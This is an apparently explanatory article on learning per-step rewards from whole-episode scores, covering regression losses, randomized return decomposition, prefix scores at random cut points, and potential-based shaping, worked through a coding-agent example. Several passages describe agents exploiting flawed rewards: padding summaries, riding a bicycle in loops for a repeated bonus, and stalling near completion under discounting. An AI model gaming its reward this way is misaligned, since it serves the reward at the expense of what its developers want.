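# Learning step-by-step rewards from whole-episode scores: regression losses, random cut points and how they fail

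## What is the problem of turning one late score into a reward for every step?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. In the textbook setting, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action. The agent chooses actions using a rule called the policy. An episode, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T in one complete run. Both the environment and the policy may involve chance, so one policy can produce many episodes. Training therefore aims to find a policy whose expected sum of rewards over an episode is as high as possible.

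The value of a state, V(s), is the average total reward the policy collects from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in the same state, counting later consequences.

All of this assumes that someone can supply a reward for every state and action, which is often not possible. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot that folds a pile of clothes. It is easy to check at the end whether the clothes are folded, but hard to say what reward each movement deserves. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, add that a person asked to rate every moment of a car's driving may refuse or take too long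 to be useful, and that users asked for a rating at every screen may lose patience and rate the product lower as a result. So the evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another model, commonly gives a single score, written G, once the episode is over.

A reward model is a learned function that supplies rewards in the evaluator's place. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it lets the agent keep practising on episodes that nobody has scored. But the evaluator scored whole episodes, and the agent learns more easily from a reward for each step, written r(s,a).

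### A coding agent that scores 8 out of 10

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, is given a bug to fix. It reads the bug report, writes a patch, runs the tests and writes a summary, and the evaluator gives the episode 8 out of 10.

The final score of 8 doesn't show how much each step contributed. Any four numbers that add up to 8 will fit, such as 2, 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 0, 0 and 8. Suppose the evaluator had also scored the work after each step, giving it 1 after the reading, 6 after the patch, 6 after the tests and 8 at the end. A cut point is the time step at which we divide an episode, a prefix is the part up to that point, and a prefix score is the evaluator's score for that part. Subtracting each prefix score from the next, and counting an empty episode as 0, gives the four steps contributions of 1, 5, 0 and 2. By this evaluator's scores, the patch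 contributed most of the points and the test run added nothing.

### Why a late score makes learning slow

The general problem is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who observed that every final success depends on a vast number of internal decisions. The learner has to work out which of those decisions mattered.

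The simplest training rule for policies, REINFORCE, shows where the cost arises. After each episode it nudges the probability of every action up or down, in proportion to some weight. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, compares the weights with and without step rewards. With a single late score, the update is

Σₜ G · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely. Every action has the same weight, G. With a reward rₖ for every step k, the update becomes

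Σₜ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

and each action's weight contains only the rewards from that moment on. Rewards that the agent has already collected cannot depend on what it does next, so leaving them in adds noise and nothing else. For the coding agent the weights are these:

| Step | Contribution | Weight with one late score | Weight with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | 1 | 8 | 8 |
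| Writes a patch | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Runs the tests | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Writes a summary | 2 | 8 | 2 |

In practice, engineers subtract a baseline from the score, such as the average score of several attempts at the same problem, but with a late score every action in the episode still gets the same number. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, called this "sucking supervision through a straw". If an agent tries several wrong approaches before it finds the right answer, training reinforces the wrong approaches too.

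The shared weight is right on average. Over enough episodes, a useless action turns up in failures about as often as in successes, so its updates cancel out. The number of episodes this takes rises with their length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If a wrong command at turn 3 makes such a run fail, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty as the command. Zhang's rough estimate is that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. It could be worse still by Jang's accounting, in which the variance of the update has one term for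 each token and one for each pair of tokens, so it can grow with the square of the length if the tokens' updates are positively correlated.

Late rewards also cause trouble for methods that estimate values. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next step, so information about a late reward moves backwards gradually. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this bias by averaging final outcomes directly, but it has to average over all the ways the episode might have continued.

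Feedback on every step is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which is feedback on the finished episode only. Jang says laboratories score whole answers because rewards for single tokens are hard to compute and often wrong, and because a criterion like "the tests pass" applies to finished work. Karpathy similarly told Patel that there is no obvious automatic way to give partial credit, and that language models used as judges are easy to fool.

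Another approach is to shorten what the evaluator looks at. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model whose sums over the clips explained people's choices. Compared with earlier work on whole trajectories, they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also tried fitting the model to each clip's true total reward by squared error, which is similar to the methods that fit scores. This did much worse than comparisons on simulated robots, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much, while on Atari games neither approach won consistently. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues returned to whole episodes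 and named the setting reinforcement learning with trajectory feedback. In their version, the agent sees the states and actions it went through and the sum of the rewards, and it estimates the step rewards from many such sums by least squares.

### The task, stated formally

The data are N pairs (τᵢ, Gᵢ), each an episode and its score. The data policy, meaning whatever policy the agent followed at the time, produced the episodes. The task is to find a function r(s,a) such that an agent that trains to maximise the expected value of

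r(s₁,a₁) + r(s₂,a₂) + … + r(s_T,a_T)

does what the evaluator wanted. More exactly, if π_r is the policy that comes out of this training, then the expected score E[G(τ)] over episodes from π_r should be close to the best that any policy could achieve.

The evaluator's score, not the reward model's total, measures how well the newly trained agent does on the episodes it produces. Those episodes may look little like the ones in the data. G does not have to be a sum. Efroni and colleagues assume that it is one, apart from random noise. An evaluator whose score equals a sum of separate contributions from the steps is called an additive evaluator. Chatterji and colleagues drop this assumption. Their evaluator gives only a pass or fail, with a probability that depends on features of the whole episode, so the best policy may have to take account of everything that has happened so far, not just the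 current state.

### Predicting scores, recovering reasons, producing a good policy

A reward model could be "good" because its sums match the evaluator's scores, because it gives each step the credit the evaluator would have given it, or because an agent learns to behave well from it. The formal task is about good behaviour, but a regression on scores measures only how well the sums match, and readers are apt to take the resulting step rewards for the evaluator's reasons. A model can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

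Suppose that in all the training episodes, the agents that wrote good patches also wrote long summaries. A reward model that credits the four steps with 1, 2, 0 and 5 may then predict every score as well as one that credits them with 1, 5, 0 and 2. The first model is wrong about why episodes score well, and an agent trained on it has a reason to pad its summaries and neglect its patches. More episodes of the same kind will not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this ambiguity for demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They find that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Their test for whether the ambiguity matters also applies to scores. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would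 have produced the same data also give the same result for that purpose.

By that test, recovering the evaluator's reasons is sometimes more than anyone needs. It has been known since work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999 that one can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are best. Here Φ is any function of the state that equals zero at the end of the episode (and rewards are not discounted). Take the bare late score as step rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8. Let Φ be the prefix score: 0 at the start, then 1, 6 and 6, and 0 again once the episode is over. The new step rewards are

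0 + 1 − 0 = 1, 0 + 6 − 1 = 5, 0 + 6 − 6 = 0, 8 + 0 − 6 = 2

which are exactly the evaluator's contributions. So, for an agent whose state includes the full record of its work, the late score and the contributions agree on what the best policy is. What the contributions buy is speed.

Conversely, watching a good policy act doesn't always show which moves mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small maze in which the first move alone determines the outcome. Any policy that makes the right first move is optimal, but its behaviour would not show that the later moves were irrelevant.

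Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train an agent well, either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train an agent arbitrarily slowly, if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the agent is likely to produce. A much less accurate model can train the agent faster. Their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported this. Accuracy here means ranking outputs correctly. A regression that reproduced the scores themselves would also preserve the differences between them, so it could not rank outputs perfectly while shrinking those differences. But if the evaluator gave nearly equal scores to the likely outputs, the regression would too. Razin and colleagues also found cases in which a learned reward model that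 spread outputs further apart worked better than the true reward.

### What a method can draw on

Methods differ mainly in where they get their information about the single steps. There are four sources:

- The whole score alone, in which case the method must find step rewards whose sums match the scores across many different episodes.
- Prefix scores, where the evaluator also judges the unfinished work at one or more cut points, and the difference between two scores belongs to the steps between them.
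- Guesses of the final score from prefixes, which come from a prefix predictor, a model trained on finished episodes; in RUDDER, the reward for a step is the change in the guess.
- Fresh runs from a cut point, where the agent finishes the task several times over from the same place and the average final score shows how promising that place was.

A prefix score and a prediction from a prefix are easy to confuse, but they can give quite different step rewards. After the tests, the evaluator rates the coding agent's work at 6 because there is no summary yet. A predictor trained on runs where this agent nearly always finished with a decent summary will predict about 8. The summary then earns 2 points under the evaluator's score but roughly nothing under the prediction, which already accounted for it. Fresh runs also estimate the likely final score, by finishing the episode from the cut point.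 This takes extra computation and requires a faithful restart. Zhang warns that feeding a language model the text of its earlier work does not restore the outside environment, which for a coding agent means the files as they stood at the cut point.

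## How can a regression on the whole score yield step rewards?

One score cannot show what each step was worth, but many scores together can, as long as the agent did different things in different episodes. Suppose the coding agent produces four episodes, and the evaluator is additive and always gives the same points for the same kind of step:

| Steps in the episode | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading, patch, tests, summary | 8 |
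| Reading, patch, summary | 8 |
| Reading, patch, tests | 6 |
| Reading, summary | 3 |

The first two episodes differ only in the tests and have equal scores, so the tests are worth 0 points. Leaving out the summary lowers the score by 2, so the summary is worth 2. The reading and the summary together are worth 3, so the reading is worth 1, and the patch must then be worth 5.

Least-squares regression does the same bookkeeping for any number of episodes, including noisy ones that no set of step rewards fits exactly. It chooses the reward model r with the smallest average value, over the episodes in the data, of

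(G(τ) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))²

The model assigns a number to every step, and training brings the sum of those numbers closer to the episode's score. Individual steps have no targets of their own. Splitting a score into step rewards is called return decomposition, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced with RUDDER.

### Visit counts, and what they leave open

When there are few enough states and actions to list, this is ordinary linear regression, as Efroni and colleagues point out. For each episode, count how often each pair of state and action occurs. The episode's total is then the sum of each count times the reward for that pair, so the counts are the inputs of the regression and the unknown rewards are its coefficients. If D is the table of counts, with one row per episode, and g is the list of scores, the solution is

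r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ Dᵀg

λ is a small positive number that makes the calculation possible when the data do not determine every coefficient, and it pulls the rewards towards zero. With only the 8-point episode as data, each of the four steps gets 8/(4 + λ), or just under 2. This equal split comes from λ, not from evidence in the score.

Changing the step rewards does not affect the regression loss if the changes sum to zero on every episode in the data. The regression therefore could not separate good patches from long summaries when the two always occurred together. Such changes are harmless if no policy could produce one without the other, because every policy's expected total reward then stays the same.

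The harmless changes to step rewards are multiplying them by a positive constant and adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that these correspond exactly to multiplying episode totals by a positive constant and shifting them. So if two reward functions give the same total on every possible episode, they can differ only by a Φ that is zero at the start, which does not affect which policies are best. A perfect fit to data that covered every possible episode would therefore be good enough for training.

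Real data fall far short of that. A thousand episodes of a thousand steps each, with no step repeated, give a thousand equations for a million unknowns. The coding agent's state includes the full record of its work, so almost no state occurs twice and counting visits is useless. The regression can still learn something because a neural network tends to give similar rewards to similar steps, so training on a patch in one episode affects the rewards it predicts for patches in others. The quality of the step rewards therefore depends as much on which steps the network treats as similar as on the scores.

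### Estimating the total from a few steps

There is also a practical obstacle. To use one score, a program has to run the reward model on every step of the episode, which is expensive when episodes are long or the model is large. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, avoid this by sampling:

1. Draw an episode with T steps and score G from the stored data.
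2. Pick K different steps at random, each equally likely. They need not be next to each other.
3. Add up the model's rewards for those K steps and multiply by T/K.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between the result and G.

Meanwhile the agent trains on the current step rewards and adds new episodes to the store, so the reward model and the policy improve in turns.

The scaled sum is right on average, but any single draw can be far off. Take the coding agent's true contributions of 1, 5, 0 and 2, and let K be 2:

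| Steps drawn | Estimated total | Squared error against 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, patch | 12 | 16 |
| Reading, tests | 2 | 36 |
| Reading, summary | 6 | 4 |
| Patch, tests | 10 | 4 |
| Patch, summary | 14 | 36 |
| Tests, summary | 4 | 16 |

The six estimates average exactly 8. Their squared errors average 18.7, even though the step rewards are perfect. Training on this loss therefore penalises the correct answer, and Theorem 1 of Ren and colleagues gives the size of the penalty:

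expected sampled loss = full loss + average over episodes of T² · Var(r) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

Var(r) is the variance of the model's rewards across the steps of one episode. The theorem follows from the standard result that the expected squared error of a noisy estimate equals the squared error of its average plus its variance. The last factor is the usual correction for drawing without replacement.

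In the example the mean reward is 2 and the variance is (1 + 9 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5, so T² · Var(r) is 56. The table compares three sets of rewards that all fit the score of 8 exactly:

| Step rewards | Penalty at K = 1 | At K = 2 | At K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 0, 2 | 56 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 192 | 64 | 0 |

The penalty is zero at any K when every step has the same reward, and largest when one step earns the whole score. If one step out of T earns the whole score, the penalty on the true rewards is G² · (T−K)/K, which becomes very large in long episodes. For 1,000 steps and K = 64, it is 14.6 times G². A model that predicted zero for every step, and so missed the score completely, would have a loss of only G².

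Ren and colleagues also describe an unbiased version that avoids the penalty by estimating the variance from the same K steps and subtracting it, so short samples can be used to minimise the full loss. This needs K to be at least 2, since variance can't be estimated from a single step.

### How far the penalty flattens the rewards

At K = 1, the model must predict the whole score from a single step. Ren and colleagues prove that if all episodes have the same length and the model is flexible enough, the best reward for a state-action pair is then the average of G/T, an equal share of the episode's score, over the episodes that contain the pair.

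Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) had already proposed this as a standalone method, called uniform redistribution, in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. They set the reward for a state-action pair to the average score of the past episodes that include it, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. This needs no reward network, only a record of past scores. They defend the equal split as the non-committal choice when nothing is known about which steps mattered. In one test, an agent had 150 steps to cross a 50-by-50 grid, and its score was the negative of its final distance from the goal. The method produced sensible rewards along the diagonal from start to goal, but the rewards stayed imprecise in the far corners, which a good policy does not need to visit.

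Averages like these depend on what else happens in the episodes where a step appears, not just on what the step contributes. Suppose half of the coding agent's episodes contain a good patch and score 8, and the other half contain a failed patch and score 3, with everything else the same. Uniform redistribution gives the good patch 2, the failed patch 0.75 and each of the remaining steps 1.375. The tests, which contribute nothing, get as much as the summary. The good patch still ranks above the failed one, but the gap between them is 1.25 instead of 5.

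Solving the same example for other values of K shows a simple pattern. The gap is 2.5 at K = 2, 3.75 at K = 3 and the full 5 at K = 4. When a single step varies and the rest of the episode does not, minimising the sampled loss recovers only K/T of the true difference. If the good or bad behaviour instead takes up m steps of the episode, all of them alike, the recovered share is

m / (m + (T−m)(T−K) / (K(T−1)))

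With 1,000 steps and K = 64, the model recovers 6 per cent of the difference made by a decisive behaviour that lasts one step, 41 per cent if it lasts 10 steps, and 88 per cent if it lasts 100. These figures assume that the model can give each kind of step its own reward and that training finds the minimum.

The differences shrink unevenly, so the learned rewards undervalue rare, decisive actions relative to habits repeated throughout the episode, and a policy can exploit that. If every difference shrank by the same factor, the ranking of policies would not change. Smoothing does much less damage for a robot learning to run, where almost every stride counts a little, than for a coding agent, where one wrong command may decide the outcome.

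### The experiments of 2021

Ren and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to move. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The simulator normally gives a reward at every step, but they withheld these rewards and gave the agent only their sum at the end. The reward model was a small two-layer network trained with K = 64, and each learning curve came from 30 runs. They compared the method with uniform redistribution, with RUDDER, with an agent that imitates its own best past episodes (GASIL), and with one that learns an extra internal reward (LIRPG).

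Randomized return decomposition generally learned faster than all four and ended with better policies. More surprisingly, the ordinary version, which includes the penalty, beat the unbiased one in most of the tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of scores. Many reward models fit the same scores, and the penalty selects a smooth one. The penalty may also make training steadier, because smoother rewards make the updates less noisy. The researchers take the result to suggest that the smoothed rewards came closer to the true objective, but the curves measure the agents' performance, which could have improved simply because smooth rewards are easier to learn from.

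They also varied K from 1 to 128. Every training batch held 256 steps, so it drew on 256 episodes at K = 1 but only 2 at K = 128. Relatively large values of K generally did better, but the improvement was marginal in most tasks. It was clear only in HalfCheetah, where episodes are longest on average because falling over does not end them. The comparison mixes two effects, since a larger K reduces both the penalty and the variety of scores in each update.

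A smaller experiment on four Atari video games used five runs per game and K = 32. The method performed best in three of them, including Pong, where a game can last more than 20,000 steps. Uniform redistribution performed best in Road Runner, possibly because it does not need to train a reward network on images.

None of these experiments tested the assumption that the score is a sum, because every score was computed by adding up true step rewards. A correct decomposition therefore always existed, and the agents did learn something about it. In the robot tasks, the learned reward for a step correlated strongly with how far the robot moved forward in that step. But an evaluator who rates a finished piece of work may not be adding up values for each step.

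### Letting a step's reward depend on what came before

One way to loosen the assumption is to let a step's reward depend on the whole episode up to that point. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) did this with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The loss is unchanged except that r now takes the full history as input. A summary could then earn 2 points after a good patch and nothing after a bad one.

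When step rewards can depend on the history, any score can be written as their sum, for instance by assigning the entire score to the last step. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the intermediate rewards are right, and the rewards learned for early steps depend even more on the network and the training.

Liu and colleagues also guard against poor step rewards. They train the policy on the step rewards, then add the leftover error, G minus the model's total, as a weight on every action. The leftover is zero if the decomposition is perfect, and if the model has learned nothing and outputs zeros, the agent trains on the late score alone. Between these extremes, the combined update is correct on average however poor the step rewards are. However, someone must score every new episode, and the noise of the late score returns to the extent that the model is wrong. On Walker2d, a simulated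 two-legged walker, the correction made training more robust when the regression had fitted badly.

Their robot experiments used five runs per task and, again, scores that were true sums of the step rewards. After 5 million steps, the agent with decomposed rewards reached 3,217 on Walker2d, against 266 for the same learning algorithm with only the late score. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it reached 1,462 against 437. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, it reached about 83,000 against 45,000. But published results for the cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies without using information about individual steps, were higher, at about 96,000.

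### What has followed

*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) later changed the regression so that the model outputs an average and an uncertainty for each step's reward, both fitted by maximum likelihood. Fixing every uncertainty at 1 and removing the random noise from training gives the ordinary squared-error loss. When the uncertainty can vary, steps with a large uncertainty influence the fit less. Xiao and Jiao report faster learning and better policies on MuJoCo and other simulated tasks.

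They developed their method because older methods treat steps as independent. As evidence against independence, they measured the correlation between true rewards at consecutive steps and found 0.92 for Hopper and 0.88 for Walker2d, but almost none for two robot-arm tasks. These correlations don't count against an additive evaluator, because a robot's score can be a plain sum of step rewards even if running well at one moment usually means running well at the next. Their own method still predicts each step's reward from that step's state and action alone. The correlations may partly explain why smoothing worked on the walking robots, where good behaviour tends to last for many steps.

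Recent methods for language models mostly build on RUDDER. SPA-RL, which Zhang describes, trains a small network to estimate an agent's progress and rewards each step by the increase in that estimate. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes reward in a similar way across segments of a model's written reasoning.

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test of randomized return decomposition on human scores. It used 1,656 recorded video conversations, averaging about half an hour each. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt, and the regression had to split that rating among the speaker's turns.

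Its mean squared error in predicting the ratings was 172, lower than the 245 for always guessing the average rating, 286 for RUDDER and 394 for uniform redistribution. But the turn rewards were nearly flat, and turns that made the listener look happy received almost the same reward as the others. Lee and colleagues then used these rewards to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Human raters judged the result worse than the original model on all eight measures. They said they would use the chatbot again after 11 per cent of its responses, compared with 28 per cent for the original.

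The flat rewards are likelier to come from having only one rating for so many turns than from the sampling penalty. One rating contains very little information about any single turn, so a regression does best by staying close to the average. They also repeated the regression with K = 160. Conversations in this collection average about 159 turns, so that sample covers a typical conversation completely and the penalty almost disappears. The rewards for happy and other turns still barely differed, and the error rose slightly to 188.

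Lee and colleagues got better results by adding a second term to the loss that pushed a turn's reward up when the listener's face showed a positive expression. The error on the ratings hardly changed, at 177, but the turn rewards varied more, and Llama 2 trained on them clearly beat the original on six of the eight measures. The reward models with and without this term predicted scores about equally well but had opposite effects on the agent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

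*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the regression on scores with a language model that reads the conversation and its rating and divides the rating among the turns. A smaller reward model then learns to imitate the division. The error fell to about 25. In the version that used only the transcript, the turn rewards added up to the ratings far more accurately than those from any regression, but they had no relation to the listener's expressions.

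## What does scoring the episode at random cut points add?

The evaluator can supply more information than a single final score by also scoring unfinished work. Write Gₖ for the prefix score after step k, with G₀ = 0 for an empty episode and G_T for the final score. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw an episode, and two cut points i and j in it at random, with i earlier than j.
2. Get the evaluator's scores for the two prefixes and subtract them.
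3. Add up the model's rewards for steps i+1 to j.
4. Adjust the model to bring the sum closer to the difference.

The loss is the average, over episodes and pairs of cut points, of

(Gⱼ − Gᵢ − (rᵢ₊₁ + … + rⱼ))²

where rₜ is short for r(sₜ, aₜ). No single paper introduces the loss in this general form. It is a synthesis of methods that each fix the cut points in some way or put something else in place of the scores, and the properties worked out below follow from the formula, not from a published theorem. If i is always 0 and j is always T, this is the whole-score regression again. If j is always i+1, every step has its own target, which amounts to process supervision.

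One version scores each episode twice, at a random cut k and at the end, giving Gₖ and G_T. The rewards up to the cut should add up to Gₖ, and the rewards after it should add up to G_T − Gₖ. This adds only one evaluation per episode, regardless of the episode's length. The evaluator must score the prefix on the work done so far, without guessing how the episode will end.

Denser scores can also take little effort to collect. In reward sketching, covered in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people draw a rough curve over the episode instead of labelling every step. If the curve shows how far the work has come, its height at any moment is a prefix score. A model can also do the scoring. *SAIL* (Sato, Iwasawa and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate how complete a robot's task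 was at evenly spaced video frames. It used the estimates to revise the robot's next attempt, not to train a reward model.

### The coding agent again

The coding agent's prefix scores were 1, 6, 6 and 8. The table shows the squared error at each possible cut for four sets of step rewards, each adding up to 8. The error is the same for the steps before the cut as for the steps after it, because each set's total matches the score for the whole episode.

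| Step rewards | Cut after reading | Cut after patch | Cut after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0, 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 1 | 36 | 36 |

All four models fit the whole-episode score equally well. More scores of the same kind could not reveal that one model gives summaries too much reward (1, 2, 0 and 5). The main benefit of cut points is that a score taken between the patch and the summary does reveal this error, even if good patches and long summaries still always occur together.

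Always cutting after the reading misses the excessive reward for the summary, and always cutting after the tests misses the equal split. Random cuts spread over many episodes catch both.

### When the choice of cut points matters

Suppose that every prefix has one fixed score and that the model can fit every difference. Let eₖ be the model's running total after k steps minus Gₖ. The error for a pair of cut points is eⱼ − eᵢ, so a loss of zero means that eᵢ = eⱼ for every pair in the data. If these pairs connect all the time points from 0 to T, directly or through other points, every eₖ equals e₀, which is zero. The model's reward for step k must then be exactly Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁.

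Under these conditions, it makes no difference whether the pairs are neighbours, random, or always include the start. However, the single-cut version links only the start, the cut and the end of each episode, so it relies on the network to generalise from similar episodes with cuts elsewhere.

The choice starts to matter when the model cannot fit every difference. Suppose a summary is worth 2 points after a good patch and nothing after a failed one, but the reward model judges the summary without looking at the patch. Half the episodes contain a good patch and have prefix scores of 1, 6, 6 and 8. The other half contain a failed patch and stay at 1 throughout. Minimising the loss gives:

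| Pairs of cut points | Good patch minus failed patch | Summary | Episode totals (true: 8 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring points only | 5 | 1 | 7 and 2 |
| One random cut per episode | 5.67 | 1 | 7.33 and 1.67 |
| Whole episode only | 7 | not determined | 8 and 1 |

Regression on neighbouring pairs recovers the patch's own contribution but gets the totals wrong. An agent trained this way undervalues a good patch by 2 points and still earns a point for summarising a failed one. The whole-episode regression gets the totals right because it credits the patch with the value of the summary it made worthwhile. Since the agent maximises totals, some long gaps are worth including even when the evaluator can score every step.

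### Noise in the scores

Real evaluators are inconsistent. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², the difference between two scores has error variance 2σ², however far apart the cut points are. Dividing that difference by the g steps between the cut points gives the average reward per step, with an error whose standard deviation is √2·σ/g.

Suppose each step of a 100-step episode adds 0.1 points, and the evaluator's scores are typically off by 1 point. Between cut points one step apart, the true score difference is 0.1 and the typical error is 1.4, so the regression has to average over about 800 similar steps to estimate a step's contribution to within about 0.05 points. Between cut points 50 steps apart, the true difference is 5 and the typical error is still 1.4, but the difference doesn't show which of the 50 steps earned the points.

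Long gaps also add noise, because they include the contributions of other steps. Suppose these contributions vary independently from episode to episode, each with variance v, and the model hasn't yet learned to account for them. A difference over g steps then measures any one of those steps with noise variance 2σ² + (g−1)v. The whole-episode score has noise variance σ² + (T−1)v, with only one σ² because an empty episode doesn't need to be scored. A neighbouring pair measures a step more precisely when (T−1)v is larger than σ², which is more likely in long episodes with a consistent evaluator. But the pair requires two scores and covers only one step, while a single whole-episode score gives some information about every step. The theory of segment feedback, covered later, addresses how many scores each design needs in total.

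Errors in prefix scores from the same episode are often correlated, which can make the difference between two scores less noisy. A rater who is generous about everything in one episode adds roughly the same amount to every prefix score, and subtracting one score from another removes it (except in pairs that start from the empty episode, whose score is fixed at 0). If the errors of two scores each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error in their difference has variance 2σ²(1−ρ), which is less than σ² when ρ exceeds one half.

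Neighbouring differences also share their errors. If G₂ is too high, step 2 looks better than it was and step 3 looks worse by the same amount. Adding up all the differences in an episode cancels every intermediate error and leaves only the error in the final score.

### Why differences cannot be collected twice

The same cancellation happens with any quantity U that has a value at every moment of an episode:

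(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. An agent whose step rewards are changes in U therefore gains no total reward by going round in circles, because the decreases in U cancel the increases. Bonuses without this property can encourage looping. In a 1998 experiment, an agent meant to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

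Telescoping also explains why adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their rule, known as potential-based shaping, allows for discounting, in which a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. The added term then becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The rule fixes only the sum of the bonuses around a loop, so single moves can still earn positive bonuses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies this point, which is commonly misread.

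The condition that Φ is zero at the end of the episode is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why it matters by writing out the total for an episode that stops after N steps:

shaped total = original total + γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), but its actions determine where the episode ends, so a nonzero Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in one state for a reward of 0 or in another for a reward of 100. If Φ is 1,000 in the first state and 10 in the second, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the agent prefers the first state whenever γ is above about 0.1. Φ(s_N) must also be 0 when an episode merely runs out of time, but the state where it stopped can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

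If Φ is zero at the end, shaping adds the same constant to every episode's total, so shaping alone gives the agent no goal. The agent needs a separate reward, which can be the evaluator's late score. Errors in a learned Φ then slow training without changing which policies are best, but someone must score every new episode. An agent trained only on changes in U needs no further scores, but its goal is to maximize U at the final state, including any errors in U.

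### What discounting does to plain differences

Many reinforcement learning programs discount, and plain differences then no longer cancel. The discounted total is

(U₁ − U₀) + γ(U₂ − U₁) + … + γ^(T−1) (U_T − U_{T−1})

Each intermediate Uₜ appears twice: with weight γ^(t−1) when the agent arrives at it, and with weight −γᵗ when the agent moves on. Collecting the terms gives

−U₀ + (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Uₜ + γ^(T−1) U_T

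where the sum runs from t = 1 to T−1. The middle term works like interest. For every step at a high level of U the agent earns a small payment, while the weight of the final level shrinks as the episode gets longer.

Discounting changes what the agent is trained to do. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.96, and an agent raises its score to 6 on the first step and wrecks the work 50 steps later. The evaluator's final score is 0, but the discounted total is 6 × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), or about 5.2, because the late damage subtracts only about 0.8.

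*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for robots rewarded for progress on a task, and calls the result a "semantic trap", in which the robot gets most of the way and then stalls. Some of the incentive to stall remains even without discounting. A robot that is 90 per cent done has already earned 0.9 and can gain only 0.1 more. If a failed attempt would undo everything, it should try to finish only if the risk of failure is below 10 per cent, whereas a robot rewarded only for finished tasks would always try.

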